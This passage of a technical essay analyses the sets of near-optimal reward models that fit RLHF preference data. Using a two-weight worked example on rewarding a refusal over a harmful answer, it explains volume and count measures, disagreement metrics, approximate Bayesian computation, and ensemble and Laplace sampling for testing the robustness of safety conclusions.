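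Doubling the tolerance multiplies the volume of the near-optimal set by 2^(d/2), which is 2 for two weights and about 2,900 for 23. With two weights, collecting four times as many comparisons of each kind makes H four times as large and cuts the area to a quarter. Near-ties still take many comparisons to settle. If the win rates stayed at 73% and 75%, developers would need about 3,700 comparisons of each kind before every model within 1.92 of the optimum scored the refusal higher.

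The set has no boundary in directions that the data do not test. Without the four safety comparisons, H would have a zero in place of 0.75 and w_s could take any value. The set is also unbounded on one side when the labels are unanimous. If the safer response had won all four comparisons, the loss would keep falling as w_s increased, and every value above 0.48 would be near-optimal. Developers often add a penalty on large weights, as *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* does. The penalty bounds the set, but in untested directions the boundary depends only on the penalty the developer chose.

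### From a volume to a count

With continuous weights and a tolerance above zero, there are infinitely many near-optimal models, so the size of the set has to be measured by volume. Semenova and colleagues define the Rashomon ratio as the volume of the near-optimal set divided by the volume of the whole class of models. The class must be bounded, and the ratio depends on the bounds. If both weights in the example may range from −5 to 5, the ratio is 3.4%. If they may range from −10 to 10, it is 0.9%, although the fit is the same.

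When the class is finite, the volume of the near-optimal set is the number of models in it. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of 8.4 × 10¹⁸ possible decision trees of depth 4 with 20 features, and reports that even large near-optimal sets of trees can make up only about 10⁻³⁷ percent of the class. A tiny ratio is compatible with millions of near-optimal models, so it doesn't show that the fitted optimum has few alternatives.

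Volume also depends on how the models are parameterized, as Semenova and colleagues point out. In the worked example, models with negative w_s occupy about 15% of the near-optimal area when plotted by their weights, but about 24% when the same models are plotted by the win rates they predict, σ(w_h) and σ(w_s). Neither figure is the probability that safety goes unrewarded, which would require a prior.

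Grouping models by their behaviour avoids this problem. Choose a finite list of test pairs and treat two reward models as the same if they prefer the same response in every pair. Consider three pairs:

- a more helpful response against a less helpful one, equally safe;
- a safer response against a less safe one, equally helpful;
- the refusal against the harmful answer.

Three yes-or-no preferences would allow eight rankings, but only six are possible because the preferences depend on the signs of w_h, w_s and w_s − w_h. If w_s is positive and w_h is negative, w_s − w_h must be positive, so the model cannot put the harmful answer first. If the signs of w_s and w_h are reversed, w_s − w_h must be negative, so the model must put the harmful answer first. The lines w_h = 0, w_s = 0 and w_s = w_h cut the plane of weights into six wedges, one for each possible ranking.

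Thomas Cover published the general count in 1965. For N test pairs and d features, the number of rankings is at most

2 × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d−1)],

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Three pairs and two features give 2 × (1 + 2) = 6. For 450 pairs and two features the limit is 900, a minute fraction of the 2⁴⁵⁰ conceivable rankings. Once there are as many features as pairs, the formula excludes nothing. The final layer of a large reward model typically combines thousands of features, so for a test set of a few hundred pairs only the fit to the data can narrow the possibilities.

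In the worked example, a tolerance of 1.92 leaves three of the six rankings, all of which favour the more helpful response in the first pair:

| Safer or less safe response first | Refusal or harmful answer first | Condition | Share of near-optimal area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer | Refusal | w_s above w_h | 60% |
| Safer | Harmful answer | w_s between 0 and w_h | 25% |
| Less safe | Harmful answer | w_s below 0 | 15% |

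### Measures of disagreement

Marx and colleagues define two measures of how much the choice of model matters. Ambiguity is the share of cases in which at least one near-optimal model contradicts the baseline, here the fitted optimum. Discrepancy is the largest share of cases in which any single near-optimal model contradicts the baseline. Both are two thirds on the three test pairs, because a single model with negative w_s reverses two of the preferences.

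Discrepancy and ambiguity can differ widely. Marx and colleagues give an example with 100 data points and four equally accurate linear classifiers. Any two classifiers disagree on 50 points, but every point receives conflicting predictions from some pair, so discrepancy is 50% and ambiguity is 100%. In data from COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, switching from the best model to one 1% less accurate changed the predictions for over 17% of people. At least one model within that tolerance changed the prediction for 44% of people. In safety tests, discrepancy measures the most results that switching to one other model could change, while ambiguity measures how many results depend on which model the developer kept.

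Marx and colleagues also prove that discrepancy on the training data cannot exceed the tolerance in error rate plus twice the baseline's error rate. This limit is reassuringly low for a classifier that is wrong 1% of the time. But the optimum in the worked example disagrees with 27% of the labels, so with a tolerance of one percentage point the limit is about 55%. Annotators disagree so often that the bound will rule out little for most reward models, and it does not apply to new test pairs.

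Counting only reversals leaves out large changes in confidence, so *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) counts the cases in which the predicted probability changes by at least a chosen amount, such as ten percentage points. In the worked example, a shift in the refusal's chance of winning from 52.6% to 96% would count, even though the refusal stays ahead.

Hsu and Calmon, in *Rashomon Capacity* (2022), measure the spread of predicted probabilities for each case separately. Their measure, based on the capacity of a communication channel, captures the most that a label drawn from a model's predicted probabilities could reveal about which near-optimal model produced it. They prove that calculating it requires no more models than there are possible outcomes, so two are enough for a comparison. For the refusal and the harmful answer, those two models predict 12% and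 96%, and the capacity is about 0.6 bits out of a possible 1.

A larger near-optimal set does not necessarily contain more disagreement. In experiments by Apicella and colleagues, changing the initial weights often produced fewer near-optimal networks but more conflicting predictions. Changing the data order or the dropped units generally produced more near-optimal networks, which agreed more closely. Safety testers should therefore report disagreement on safety-relevant pairs alongside any estimate of the set's size.

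### Volume in neural networks

The ellipsoid formula fails for neural networks because many parameter settings compute the same function. In the tiny network from earlier, the output depends only on the product of b and c. If the loss is lowest when that product is 6, the best settings form a curve. The loss is constant along the curve, so H has no curvature in that direction. Within any bounded region, the near-optimal settings form a strip around the curve. The strip's width, and therefore its area, grows with √ε, whereas the area in the worked example, which also has two parameters, grows with ε.

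*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) describes this with an exponent λ. For a small tolerance ε, the volume of near-optimal settings around a minimum is proportional to ε^λ, apart from a possible logarithmic factor, so a lower λ means that the region shrinks more slowly as the tolerance tightens. When the loss is a bowl in all d directions, λ is d/2, which is 1 in two dimensions. The strip has λ = ½. In one of the paper's examples, the loss w₁²w₂⁴ has λ = ¼, so dividing the tolerance by 16 only halves the near-optimal area, while for a two-dimensional bowl it would divide the area by 16.

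To estimate λ, Lau and colleagues start from the trained network and run gradient descent with added noise and a pull back towards the starting point. They then compute

λ̂ = (average summed loss of the perturbed networks − summed loss of the trained network) / log n,

where n is the number of training examples. If the noise barely raises the loss, the network sits in a wide flat region and λ̂ is small. The estimates matched the known values for deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters. Such networks are a special case, however. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) notes that finding the coefficient usually takes mathematical analysis specific to each model. Lau and colleagues could not calibrate their estimates for ResNet18, an image classifier, because nobody knows its true value. They suggest comparing estimates only between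 networks trained in similar ways.

λ only partly describes how large a near-optimal set of reward models is. It describes how the set's volume changes as the tolerance approaches zero, but a practical tolerance may be too far from zero for that description to apply. It also measures parameter settings rather than distinct reward models. A large volume does not guarantee that training will find the models inside it, and *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists as an open question whether this geometry predicts which solutions gradient descent selects.

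Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, directly estimate the volume of the region around a trained network where behaviour is nearly the same. They measure this volume as the probability that randomly initialised weights would land in the region. For Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million parameters, they allowed an average KL divergence of up to 0.01 nats from the trained model's predictions and estimated a probability of about 1 in 10^(360,000,000).

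Scherlis and Belrose's method picks random directions from the trained network and measures how far the parameters can move along each before behaviour changes too much. It estimates the volume by raising each distance to the power of the number of parameters and averaging the results. A few very flat directions contribute nearly all of the volume, and a random sample almost never includes them, so this simple estimate is typically millions of orders of magnitude too low. Scherlis and Belrose reduce the error by favouring flatter directions, which they identify from statistics that the Adam training algorithm already stores. They still do not know how close the improved estimates are to the true volume.

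For Pythia, the volume grew with the tolerance at roughly the rate expected of a quadratic bowl. At that rate, doubling the tolerance multiplies the volume by about 10^(4,700,000), which changes the exponent in the estimate by only about 1%. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that they did not see the slower growth found with the local learning coefficient because they measured changes in behaviour instead of training loss, and because they weighted parameters by the initialisation distribution, which limits the volume in flat directions.

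The method also covers only points that can be reached in a straight line from the trained network without leaving the region. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) adds that random directions can happen to align with the flat axes of a small region and make it look larger than other regions. More importantly for safety testing, a volume defined by similar behaviour measures only how much of parameter space produces roughly the same function. The near-optimal set also includes models that fit the labels equally well but behave differently elsewhere, and these are the models that could overturn a safety conclusion.

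Scherlis and Belrose tested their method on a small digit classifier, an image network with 3.4 million parameters and Pythia 31M. No published study appears to have applied their method or the local learning coefficient to a reward model, so there is no reliable figure for the size of a real near-optimal set. Measuring disagreement may not require that figure, since *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) found that small, varied sets of models closely approximated the ambiguity of about two million near-optimal decision trees. Those sets had to be varied by changing the data as well as the models' parameters, and training more copies with the same recipe would not necessarily provide enough variety.

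## Sampling reward models by approximate Bayesian computation

Developers can test a safety conclusion against many near-optimal reward models if they can draw models from the near-optimal set, even without knowing its size. Approximate Bayesian computation (ABC) is a simple way to draw them. It picks candidate parameters at random, simulates the labels an annotator would give if each candidate were correct, and keeps the candidates whose simulated labels resemble the real ones.

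The kept candidates are a sample from an approximate posterior. A posterior is a probability distribution over reward models that combines the preference data with a prior, a distribution the developer chooses before seeing the labels. It gives each group of models a probability, while the near-optimal set only separates models that fit the data from models that don't. The developer can use these probabilities to estimate how likely a safety conclusion is to fail, given the prior.

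### Rejection ABC in the worked example

The basic version is called rejection ABC. Sadegh and Vrugt (2013), in *Bridging the gap between GLUE and formal statistical approaches*, describe it for models of river flow, but the steps are the same for reward models:

1. Draw parameters from the prior.
2. Simulate a dataset as if those parameters were the true ones.
3. Reduce the simulated data and the real data to summary statistics, such as win rates, and measure the distance between them.
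4. Keep the parameters if the distance is within a tolerance, and discard them otherwise.

The tolerance here limits the distance between two datasets, whereas the tolerance that defines the near-optimal set limits the excess loss.

We can apply this to the worked example by holding w_h at 0.99, so that only w_s is uncertain. The probability that an annotator picks the safer response is p = σ(w_s), and the prior on p is uniform between 0 and 1. Each draw of p produces four simulated choices, and the summary is the number of times the safer response wins. In the real data it won three times.

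A draw of p = 0.9 reproduces exactly three wins 29% of the time, while a draw of p = 0.2 does so less than 3% of the time. Under this prior, the five possible counts, from zero to four wins, are equally likely when averaged over draws of p, so the procedure accepts one draw in five on average. The accepted values follow the Beta(4,2) distribution, whose density is proportional to p³(1 − p). The probability that an accepted value is below p is 5p⁴ − 4p⁵.

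About 81% of the kept models reward safety, meaning that p is above 0.5. About 41% score the refusal above the harmful answer, which requires w_s above 0.99, or equivalently p above 0.73. The fitted optimum meets both conditions because it lies at the peak of the distribution, where p = 0.75. But more of the distribution lies below 0.73 than above it, so most of the kept models score the harmful answer above the refusal.

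Loosening the tolerance saves simulations and changes the answer:

| Simulated wins accepted | Draws accepted | Kept models that reward safety | Kept models that score the refusal higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20% | 81% | 41% |
| 2 to 4 | 60% | 76% | 44% |
| 1 to 4 | 80% | 62% | 34% |
| 0 to 4 | 100% | 50% | 27% |

The last row is the prior, because the procedure accepts every draw. As the tolerance loosens, the share of models that favour the refusal rises before it falls. It rises at first because 79% of the draws that produced four wins favour the refusal, which more than offsets the draws that produced two. A loose tolerance can therefore make a safety conclusion look either stronger or weaker.

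### What the summaries leave out

Counting wins loses no information about w_s, because the two responses differ by one unit in all four safety comparisons, so it doesn't matter which one the safer response lost. Statisticians call such a summary sufficient. Requiring the simulated labels to match in order as well would give the same Beta(4,2) distribution but accept only one draw in 20.

Matching a poorly chosen summary exactly can leave the prior almost unchanged. Suppose a developer simulates all 104 comparisons and keeps the draws in which the better response wins 76 times in total, as in the real data. Random variation in the 100 helpfulness comparisons hides the effect of the four safety comparisons on that total. About 52% of the kept models reward safety and 28% score the refusal higher, compared with 50% and 27% in the prior. Developers who want to test a safety conclusion should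 match the win rates on safety comparisons separately.

Sadegh and Vrugt show the same effect with a simple river model that has one unknown constant, whose true value is 2. When they compared only the average flow, the accepted values covered much of the prior range from 0 to 4. Adding the standard deviation of the flow narrowed the range considerably. Using the full likelihood instead narrowed it much further, to between 1.95 and 2.05.

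Dimitrakakis and Tziortziotis (2013), in *ABC Reinforcement Learning*, give a general bound on the error. They prove that the KL divergence between the true posterior and the ABC posterior is at most

ln |A| + 2Lε.

Here ε is the tolerance, |A| is the number of possible datasets that count as a match, and L is the most the log-likelihood can change per unit of distance between summaries. The bound shows what drives the error, but it can be very loose. If w_s lies between −5 and 5 and the tolerance is one win, the bound is about 14 nats, while the actual divergence is below 0.1. If w_s can take any value, no finite L exists and the bound doesn't apply.

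In their experiments, they sampled simulators of an environment rather than reward functions. In two control tasks, they knew the form of the simulator but not its six or seven parameters, such as gravity or the mass of a pendulum. They drew each parameter from between half and one and a half times its true value, kept the first simulator whose average return came close to the observed one, and optimised a policy in it. On the pendulum task, the resulting policies were significantly better than those from a standard method that learned directly from the observed data. On the other task, driving a car up a hill, ABC did well with little data but fell behind as the amount of data grew.

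Dimitrakakis and Tziortziotis attribute the difference partly to the summary. The best policies for very different pendulums are similar, so a rough match was good enough. In the car task, the policy depended on where the goal was, and the data did not determine this. Reward models could have the same problem if simulated labels can match the overall win rates with almost any weight on safety. Their program also doubled the tolerance whenever it ran out of draws without accepting one, so readers of such a result need to know the final tolerance as well as the initial one.

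### Markov chain and sequential versions

Rejection ABC uses most of its simulations on candidates that are unlikely to match the data. Marjoram and colleagues proposed a Markov chain version in 2003. It starts from a candidate that has already passed and makes a small random change to it. If the data simulated from the new candidate fall outside the tolerance, the chain keeps the old candidate and counts it again. If they fall within the tolerance, the chain moves to the new candidate, though it sometimes stays at the old one if the new one has a lower prior probability.

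In the worked example, a chain near p = 0.75 reproduces the three wins in 42% of simulations, against 20% for draws from the prior. This advantage is larger when good candidates occupy a small part of the prior. But successive draws resemble each other, so a thousand steps carry less information than a thousand independent draws. The chain may also never cross the gap between two separate groups of good models. If one group passes a safety check and the other fails it, the sample could miss the failures entirely.

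The sequential Monte Carlo version moves a population of candidates through several rounds, tightening the tolerance each time. Sadegh and Vrugt use a variant called population Monte Carlo. The first round is ordinary rejection ABC with a loose tolerance. In each later round, the sampler picks a survivor from the previous round, adds random noise to its parameters, simulates new data, and keeps the new candidate if its data fall within a tighter tolerance of the observed data. They set each new tolerance so that the closest tenth of the previous round's survivors would meet it. Because later rounds no longer draw from the prior, the sampler weights each kept candidate by its prior density divided by its density under the proposal distribution.

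With one parameter there is little to gain. If the first round accepts two to four wins and the second requires exactly three, the second round accepts about 28% of its draws if the added noise is small, and the first round also costs simulations. The gains are much greater with more parameters. Sadegh and Vrugt compared the sequential sampler with a method that spreads its draws across the whole prior, as rejection ABC does, on five years of flow data from the French Broad River in North Carolina:

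| River model | Parameters | Acceptance, draws from the prior | Acceptance, sequential | Simulations for 1,000 kept models, draws from the prior | Simulations for 1,000 kept models, sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hmodel | 7 | 0.06% | 0.50% | 1,608,810 | 201,192 |
| SAC-SMA | 13 | 0.016% | 0.41% | 6,110,640 | 242,004 |

They extrapolated the total number of simulations needed when drawing from the prior, using shorter runs that found only 100 and 300 acceptable models. Compared with those totals, the sequential sampler needed about an eighth as many simulations with seven parameters and a twenty-fifth as many with 13.

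A sampler can combine the two approaches. Guo, Ho and Singh (2025), in *Bayesian learning of the optimal action-value function in a Markov decision process*, move a population of samples through a series of distributions and use Markov chain steps to spread it out, which reduces the risk that all the samples stay around one peak. Their method computes a likelihood, so it isn't ABC, but it lowers an artificial noise level in stages, much as sequential ABC lowers the tolerance. As in ABC, a lower level approximates the true posterior better but makes sampling harder.

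### When the annotator is a simulator

The worked example as it stands does not need ABC. The Bradley-Terry model gives the probability of three wins in four as 4p³(1 − p), and multiplying this by a flat prior gives the Beta(4,2) distribution directly. With more weights, developers can still compute the likelihood and use it to sample. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021) does this for comparisons between trajectories, and *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis, 2011) does it for an expert's actions. In such cases ABC adds computation and approximation error without any benefit.

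ABC is useful when a developer can simulate an annotator but cannot calculate the probability of the annotator's labels. Suppose an annotator reads pairs of long responses sentence by sentence, tires as the session goes on, and sometimes stops before reaching a dangerous instruction. To calculate the probability of a set of labels, the developer would have to sum over every combination of places where the annotator might have stopped reading. There can be too many combinations for this to be feasible, even though simulating one session is easy.

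A much simpler version shows how the assumption affects the results. If an annotator overlooks the safety difference half the time and guesses in those cases, only the simulation step changes, and the safer response now wins with probability 0.25 + 0.5p. If the developer again keeps the draws that give exactly three wins, 72% of the kept models reward safety and 44% score the refusal higher. If the developer doesn't know how often the annotator notices the difference and draws that rate uniformly between 0 and 1, the figures are 70% and 40%.

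These results are close to the original 81% and 41% because four labels carry little information under any assumption. With thousands of labels and a win rate still at 75%, w_s would be about 1.10 if the annotator were attentive, but extremely large if the annotator guessed half the time, because such an annotator can never exceed 75%. Xing's analysis of limited attention implies that we can't tell from the labels alone which assumption is right. ABC would therefore return a mixture of the two determined by the prior on attentiveness.

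The decision makers simulated in ABC do not have to weigh scores. *Simple trees in complex forests* (2016) applies ABC to Take The Best, a rule of thumb in which a person considers one cue at a time and chooses using the first cue that distinguishes the options. An annotator who always checks length before content would behave this way.

Kangasrääsiö and Kaski (2017), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Summary Data*, work on a problem closer to inferring rewards from people's behaviour. They study what an observer can learn about an agent's reward function from a summary of what it did, such as how long a commuter took to get to work. Computing the exact likelihood requires summing over every route that could have taken that long, and the number of routes grows exponentially with their length.

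They first tested ABC on a grid where an agent crosses different kinds of terrain, each with an unknown penalty, to reach a goal in the centre. The observer knows only the starting cell and the number of steps. For each candidate set of penalties, their algorithm computes the best policy, simulates journeys and compares their lengths with the observed ones. Each trial takes a lot of computation, so the algorithm fits a smooth statistical model of how the mismatch depends on the penalties and uses it to choose which candidates to try next. Across 30 repetitions, ABC recovered the penalties about as accurately as the exact method, and it ran on larger grids where the exact method was impractical. In one representative case, the posterior determined the ratio of the penalties well but not their overall scale. A single best estimate would not have shown this uncertainty about scale, which also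 matters in RLHF.

Kangasrääsiö and Kaski's second test used data from real people searching for an item in a drop-down menu. The simulated user moves its eyes between items, may remember the layout, and loses reward for each millisecond spent. Using ABC on task completion times alone, they estimated that each eye fixation lasted about 260 milliseconds, but the probability of remembering the menu and the time taken to select an item remained uncertain. The best-fitting simulation took 980 milliseconds on average when the item was present, close to the 970 in the data, but it made 3.1 eye movements where people made 2.2. A simulator can therefore match the summaries it was fitted to and still be wrong about how people reach their decisions. Simulated annotators would need a similar check against behaviour that the developer did not use for fitting.

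### Equifinality and GLUE

Hydrologists dealt with the problem of many equally good models, which they call equifinality, long before machine learning researchers did. A model of how rain becomes river flow may have a dozen parameters, and very different settings can reproduce the same flow record about equally well. In 1992 Beven and Binley proposed generalised likelihood uncertainty estimation (GLUE), in which the modeller draws many settings, runs the model with each, keeps those that fit acceptably (called "behavioural") and uses all of them to make predictions. This is similar to testing a safety conclusion on every reward model that fits the preference data.

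GLUE's supporters argue that a formal likelihood requires assumptions about errors that nobody can justify for a real river, and that using one can therefore rule out useful models. Sadegh and Vrugt's results partly support them. For the 13-parameter model of the French Broad River, the formal method's 95% range for parameter uncertainty alone contained 12% of the flows in a later test period, while GLUE's range contained 71%. Similarly, if annotators don't follow the Bradley-Terry model, a posterior over reward models based on it may be far too narrow.

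Critics object that GLUE is subjective and lacks a sound mathematical basis. The modeller chooses the threshold for an acceptable model, and a different threshold gives a different collection of models. The same objection applies to the tolerance that defines a near-optimal set.

Sadegh and Vrugt answer by arguing that one version of GLUE is a special case of ABC if each observation counts as a summary statistic. In that version, the modeller sets limits around each observation and keeps the settings whose predictions fall within them. In their tests, the two methods gave nearly identical distributions of parameters. Their sampler also tightened the threshold until it could make little further progress, which makes the choice of threshold less arbitrary and can expose a poor model. For the Leaf River in Mississippi, the best settings it found put only about 56% of the observations within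 the limits. A near-optimal set defined relative to the best available model would hide such a failure, because that model always qualifies, however poorly it fits.

Scheidegger, Rieckermann and colleagues (2013), in *Interactive comment on “Approximate Bayesian Computation in hydrologic modeling”*, objected to an earlier draft of this argument. They wrote that ABC avoids calculating a likelihood but still requires explicit assumptions about how errors arise, because it must simulate data with random errors included. Sadegh and Vrugt had compared the observations with predictions that contained no randomness. In the final paper, Sadegh and Vrugt added random measurement error to one of their models and got similar results, which they attributed to the limits being much wider than the measurement error. They also conceded that such wide limits call for caution in interpreting the posterior.

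The worked example suggests that Scheidegger and colleagues have the stronger argument here. Suppose a simulated annotator always picks the response with the higher score. Any positive w_s then produces four wins and any negative w_s produces none, so no draw can match the three real wins exactly. With a tolerance of one win, the procedure keeps every positive w_s and rejects every negative one. All the kept models reward safety, and 54% score the refusal higher. When the annotator instead chooses at random according to the Bradley-Terry model, the figures at the same tolerance are 76% and 44%. The steps are the same in both cases, but leaving out the randomness makes uncertain evidence that the model rewards safety look conclusive.

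### The prior and the number of parameters

An ABC sample depends on the prior as well as the labels, and with few labels the prior can determine the result. The 41% figure came from treating every win rate p as equally likely. A developer might instead treat every w_s between −5 and 5 as equally likely, which sounds just as neutral but gives more weight to win rates near 0 and 1. With the same requirement of exactly three wins, about 87% of the kept models then reward safety and 60% score the refusal higher. The conclusion that the refusal scores higher goes from probably false to probably true, though the labels are the same. When a result depends this much on the prior, collecting more comparisons on the safety question will help far more than drawing more samples.

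Exact matches also quickly become rarer as parameters are added. If w_h is uncertain too, with a flat prior on its win rate, a draw must reproduce 73 wins in 100 as well as three in four, and only one draw in 505 does both. With 23 weights, each tested separately by four comparisons, matching every count would take about 10¹⁶ draws for each acceptance. A sequential sampler would reduce this number. A looser tolerance would too, but it would also make the sample less informative.

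Rejection sampling won't work for a neural reward model. The near-optimal set could be enormously larger than the region that Scherlis and Belrose measured around a small language model and still be too small to hit by chance. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski suggest searching a smaller subspace where most of the interesting variation occurs. A developer could do this by freezing the network and sampling only a few weights that combine its features, but the sample would then miss any disagreement between reward models that arises in the frozen part.

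No published work appears to have sampled a neural reward model by ABC. Recent Bayesian work uses the likelihood instead. For example, *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) samples network parameters from a learned posterior, and *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) approximates a distribution over the preference probability for each pair of responses.

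## Sampling neural reward models with ensembles and Bayesian approximations

Neural reward models have too many parameters for rejection sampling, so developers start from a network that already fits the preference data. They can repeat its training to get more networks like it, or make small changes to it. Either way, they sample only part of the near-optimal set.

| Method | What varies | Cost of each extra model | What all the models share |
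|---|---|---|---|
| New fine-tuning seed | Data order, starting output layer, dropout during training | A full fine-tuning run | Pretrained starting weights |
| New pretraining seed | All the weights | A pretraining run and a fine-tuning run | Architecture and training recipe |
| Low-rank adapters | Small matrices added to the layers | A cheaper fine-tuning run | Frozen base model |
| Separate heads | A small network on top of the base model | Very little | The base model's representation of each response |
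| Dropout at inference | Which units the network leaves out | One pass per response | One set of trained weights |
| Laplace approximation | Weights near the fitted optimum | Little, after a costly measurement of curvature | One region around the optimum |
| Markov chain on the last layer | Last-layer weights | Very little | The base model's representation of each response |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | Weights pushed to change one chosen preference | Two searches per test pair | The region a search can reach from the trained network |

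### The check that every draw must pass

None of these methods guarantees that a sampled model fits the labels well enough, so the developer should compute each model's summed loss on the original comparisons and keep the model only if that loss is at most L(θ̂) + ε.

The check applies to each member of an ensemble separately, because the ensemble's average can fit well while some of its members lie outside the near-optimal set. For example, if one reward model scores the preferred response 3 points above the rejected one and another scores it 1 point below, their losses are 0.05 and 1.31, an average of 0.68. Averaging their scores puts the preferred response 1 point ahead, for a loss of 0.31.

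Some samplers build in a similar check. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of uncertainty methods for fine-tuned language models, includes a sampler that adds random noise to a trained model. The sampler searches for the largest noise level that keeps performance on a reference dataset within a tolerance. For a reward model, the developer could measure performance by the summed Bradley-Terry loss, but would still need to check individual draws.

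### Repeating the training with new seeds

A seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator. Fine-tuning with a different seed changes the order of the comparisons, the starting weights of the output layer and the units that dropout removes during training.

Differences among the resulting models reflect variation in the training procedure, which can be much smaller than the variation the data allow. In the worked example the loss has a single lowest point, so a hundred runs with different seeds would all return w_h = 0.99 and w_s = 1.10. All of them would score the refusal higher, although many near-optimal models score the harmful answer higher. Samplawski and colleagues write that ensembles of this kind sample from the true posterior in principle. The worked example is a counterexample, because its posterior is wide and the ensemble has no spread.

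Resampling the data adds some of the missing variation. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, notes that some ensembles train each member on a bootstrapped dataset, made by randomly sampling the comparisons with repeats allowed. If a developer resamples the four safety labels this way, the safer response wins twice in 21% of resamples, three times in 42% and all four times in 32%. Two wins give w_s = 0, which passes the loss check at a tolerance of 1.92. With four wins, w_s grows towards infinity unless a penalty limits it, and any value above 4.1 fails the check.

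The most detailed evidence on seeds comes from classifiers. Apicella and colleagues trained their pools of 100 networks on three tabular and two image datasets, using four batch sizes for each. In some pools they varied only one source of randomness, and in others they varied the initial weights, data order and dropout together. They counted a network as near-optimal if its test accuracy was within a set tolerance of the best in its pool, and they used ten tolerances from 0.1 to 3 percentage points.

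On a dataset of spoken letters, accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.6 to 1.8 percentage points when the initial weights varied and 0.8 to 1.1 points when dropout varied. Varying all three sources of variation at once gave much the same results as varying the initial weights alone. The differences between sources were smaller on images, but near-optimal networks still gave conflicting predictions for up to about half of the test images in CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The share was typically below 20% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images.

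Small pools gave unreliable estimates of the share of networks that were near-optimal. Estimates from ten networks typically differed from the estimate based on all 100 by 14 percentage points, and estimates from 50 networks differed by 3 points. An ensemble of five or ten reward models may be too small for the same purpose, although the number needed could vary by task.

None of these networks was a reward model, and all started from random weights. A reward model normally starts from a pretrained language model, so changing the fine-tuning seed leaves almost all of its initial weights unchanged. If initial weights matter as much for reward models as they did for the tabular classifiers, varying only the fine-tuning seed will miss much of the possible disagreement.

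The reward models in an ensemble can each start from a base model pretrained with a different random seed, rather than sharing one base. Eisenstein and colleagues built ensembles this way and compared them with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning seed. Pretraining is so expensive that few developers could do this with a large model. The bases also usually share an architecture and pretraining text, so the ensemble won't include reward models that would result from a different architecture or different text.

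### Adapters and heads on a shared base model

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the number of weights a developer must train and store for each extra model. It freezes a layer's weight matrix W₀ and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product it adds to W₀. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 16.8 million weights, while a rank-8 adapter for it has 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536. Ten adapters still take ten training runs, but the developer stores one base model and ten small files.

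Training a set of separate heads on one base model takes even less compute. The base model turns each prompt and response into a list of numbers called an embedding, and each head is a small network that converts the embedding into a score. The developer computes the embeddings once and reuses them to train as many heads as needed.

The shared base model limits what these ensembles can find. If it maps a clean refusal and a refusal that leaks a dangerous detail to the same embedding, each head must score the two equally. Adapters can change the embedding, but only through low-rank changes to the same base model, so agreement among them may reflect that model more than the preference labels.

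Heads trained on comparisons can also appear to disagree when they don't, because each one can add its own constant to every score for a prompt. RewardUQ reduces this spurious spread with a penalty that keeps rewards close to zero, and calls the penalty a crucial step that developers often overlook. Measuring the spread of the score difference between two responses to the same prompt is a simpler way to test a safety conclusion.

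### Dropout at inference

Dropout randomly removes some of a network's units during training to reduce overfitting. Developers usually turn it off afterwards, but leaving it on produces a slightly different network for each random choice of units, so a single trained model can yield thousands of sampled networks. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji, 2026) sampled 5,000 classifiers at each of ten dropout rates from 1% to 10%.

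Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation*, derive a link between dropout settings and the set of near-optimal classifiers. In their experiments, dropout measured disagreement between models' predictions better than the methods they compared it with, and ran up to 20 to 5,000 times faster.

With a pairwise loss, both responses must pass through the network with the same dropout mask. Suppose two responses each have a safety level of 5, but a mask removes the safety weight for only one of them. At a 10% dropout rate, the other would lead by about 6 points although the two are equally safe. The same mask must also apply to every prompt, because a new mask for each one would mix many reward models together.

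In the worked example, dropout can reach only a small part of the near-optimal set. At a 10% rate, standard dropout sets each weight to zero with probability 0.1 and otherwise divides it by 0.9. Draws that remove w_h raise the loss by about 11 and fail the check, while draws that remove only w_s raise it by less than 1 and pass. Of the models that pass, 90% reward safety and 10% give it no weight. None penalises safety, even though the near-optimal set extends to w_s = −0.95, because dropout can remove or rescale a weight but cannot reverse its sign. Dropout is more flexible in a deep network, where removing a unit can reverse the balance among those that remain, but every draw still comes from one set of trained weights.

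### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation treats the loss around the fitted optimum as a bowl and draws parameters from the bell-shaped distribution that matches it:

θ ~ N(θ̂, (F + λI)⁻¹).

θ is a drawn set of parameters, and θ̂ is the fitted optimum. N is a normal distribution with the given mean and covariance. F is the Fisher information, a matrix that measures how strongly the data constrain each combination of parameters. I is the identity matrix, and λ is the strength of a prior that favours parameters near zero. Taking the inverse gives a small variance in directions that the data constrain tightly and a variance of 1/λ in directions that the data do not constrain at all.

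In the worked example, the entries of F are 19.71 for w_h and 0.75 for w_s. With λ close to zero, the draws of w_s have a mean of 1.10 and a standard deviation of 1.15. About 83% of draws reward safety, and 54% score the refusal higher. About 86% of all draws pass the loss check at a tolerance of 1.92, and 88% of those reward safety.

With only four safety labels, the prior and the choice of centre can change these figures considerably. If λ is 1 and the centre stays at 1.10, the share that reward safety rises to 93%. If the centre moves to the optimum of the penalised loss, where w_s is 0.51, the share falls to 76%. Samplawski and colleagues keep the centre at the parameters found by ordinary fine-tuning, while RewardUQ uses the penalised optimum.

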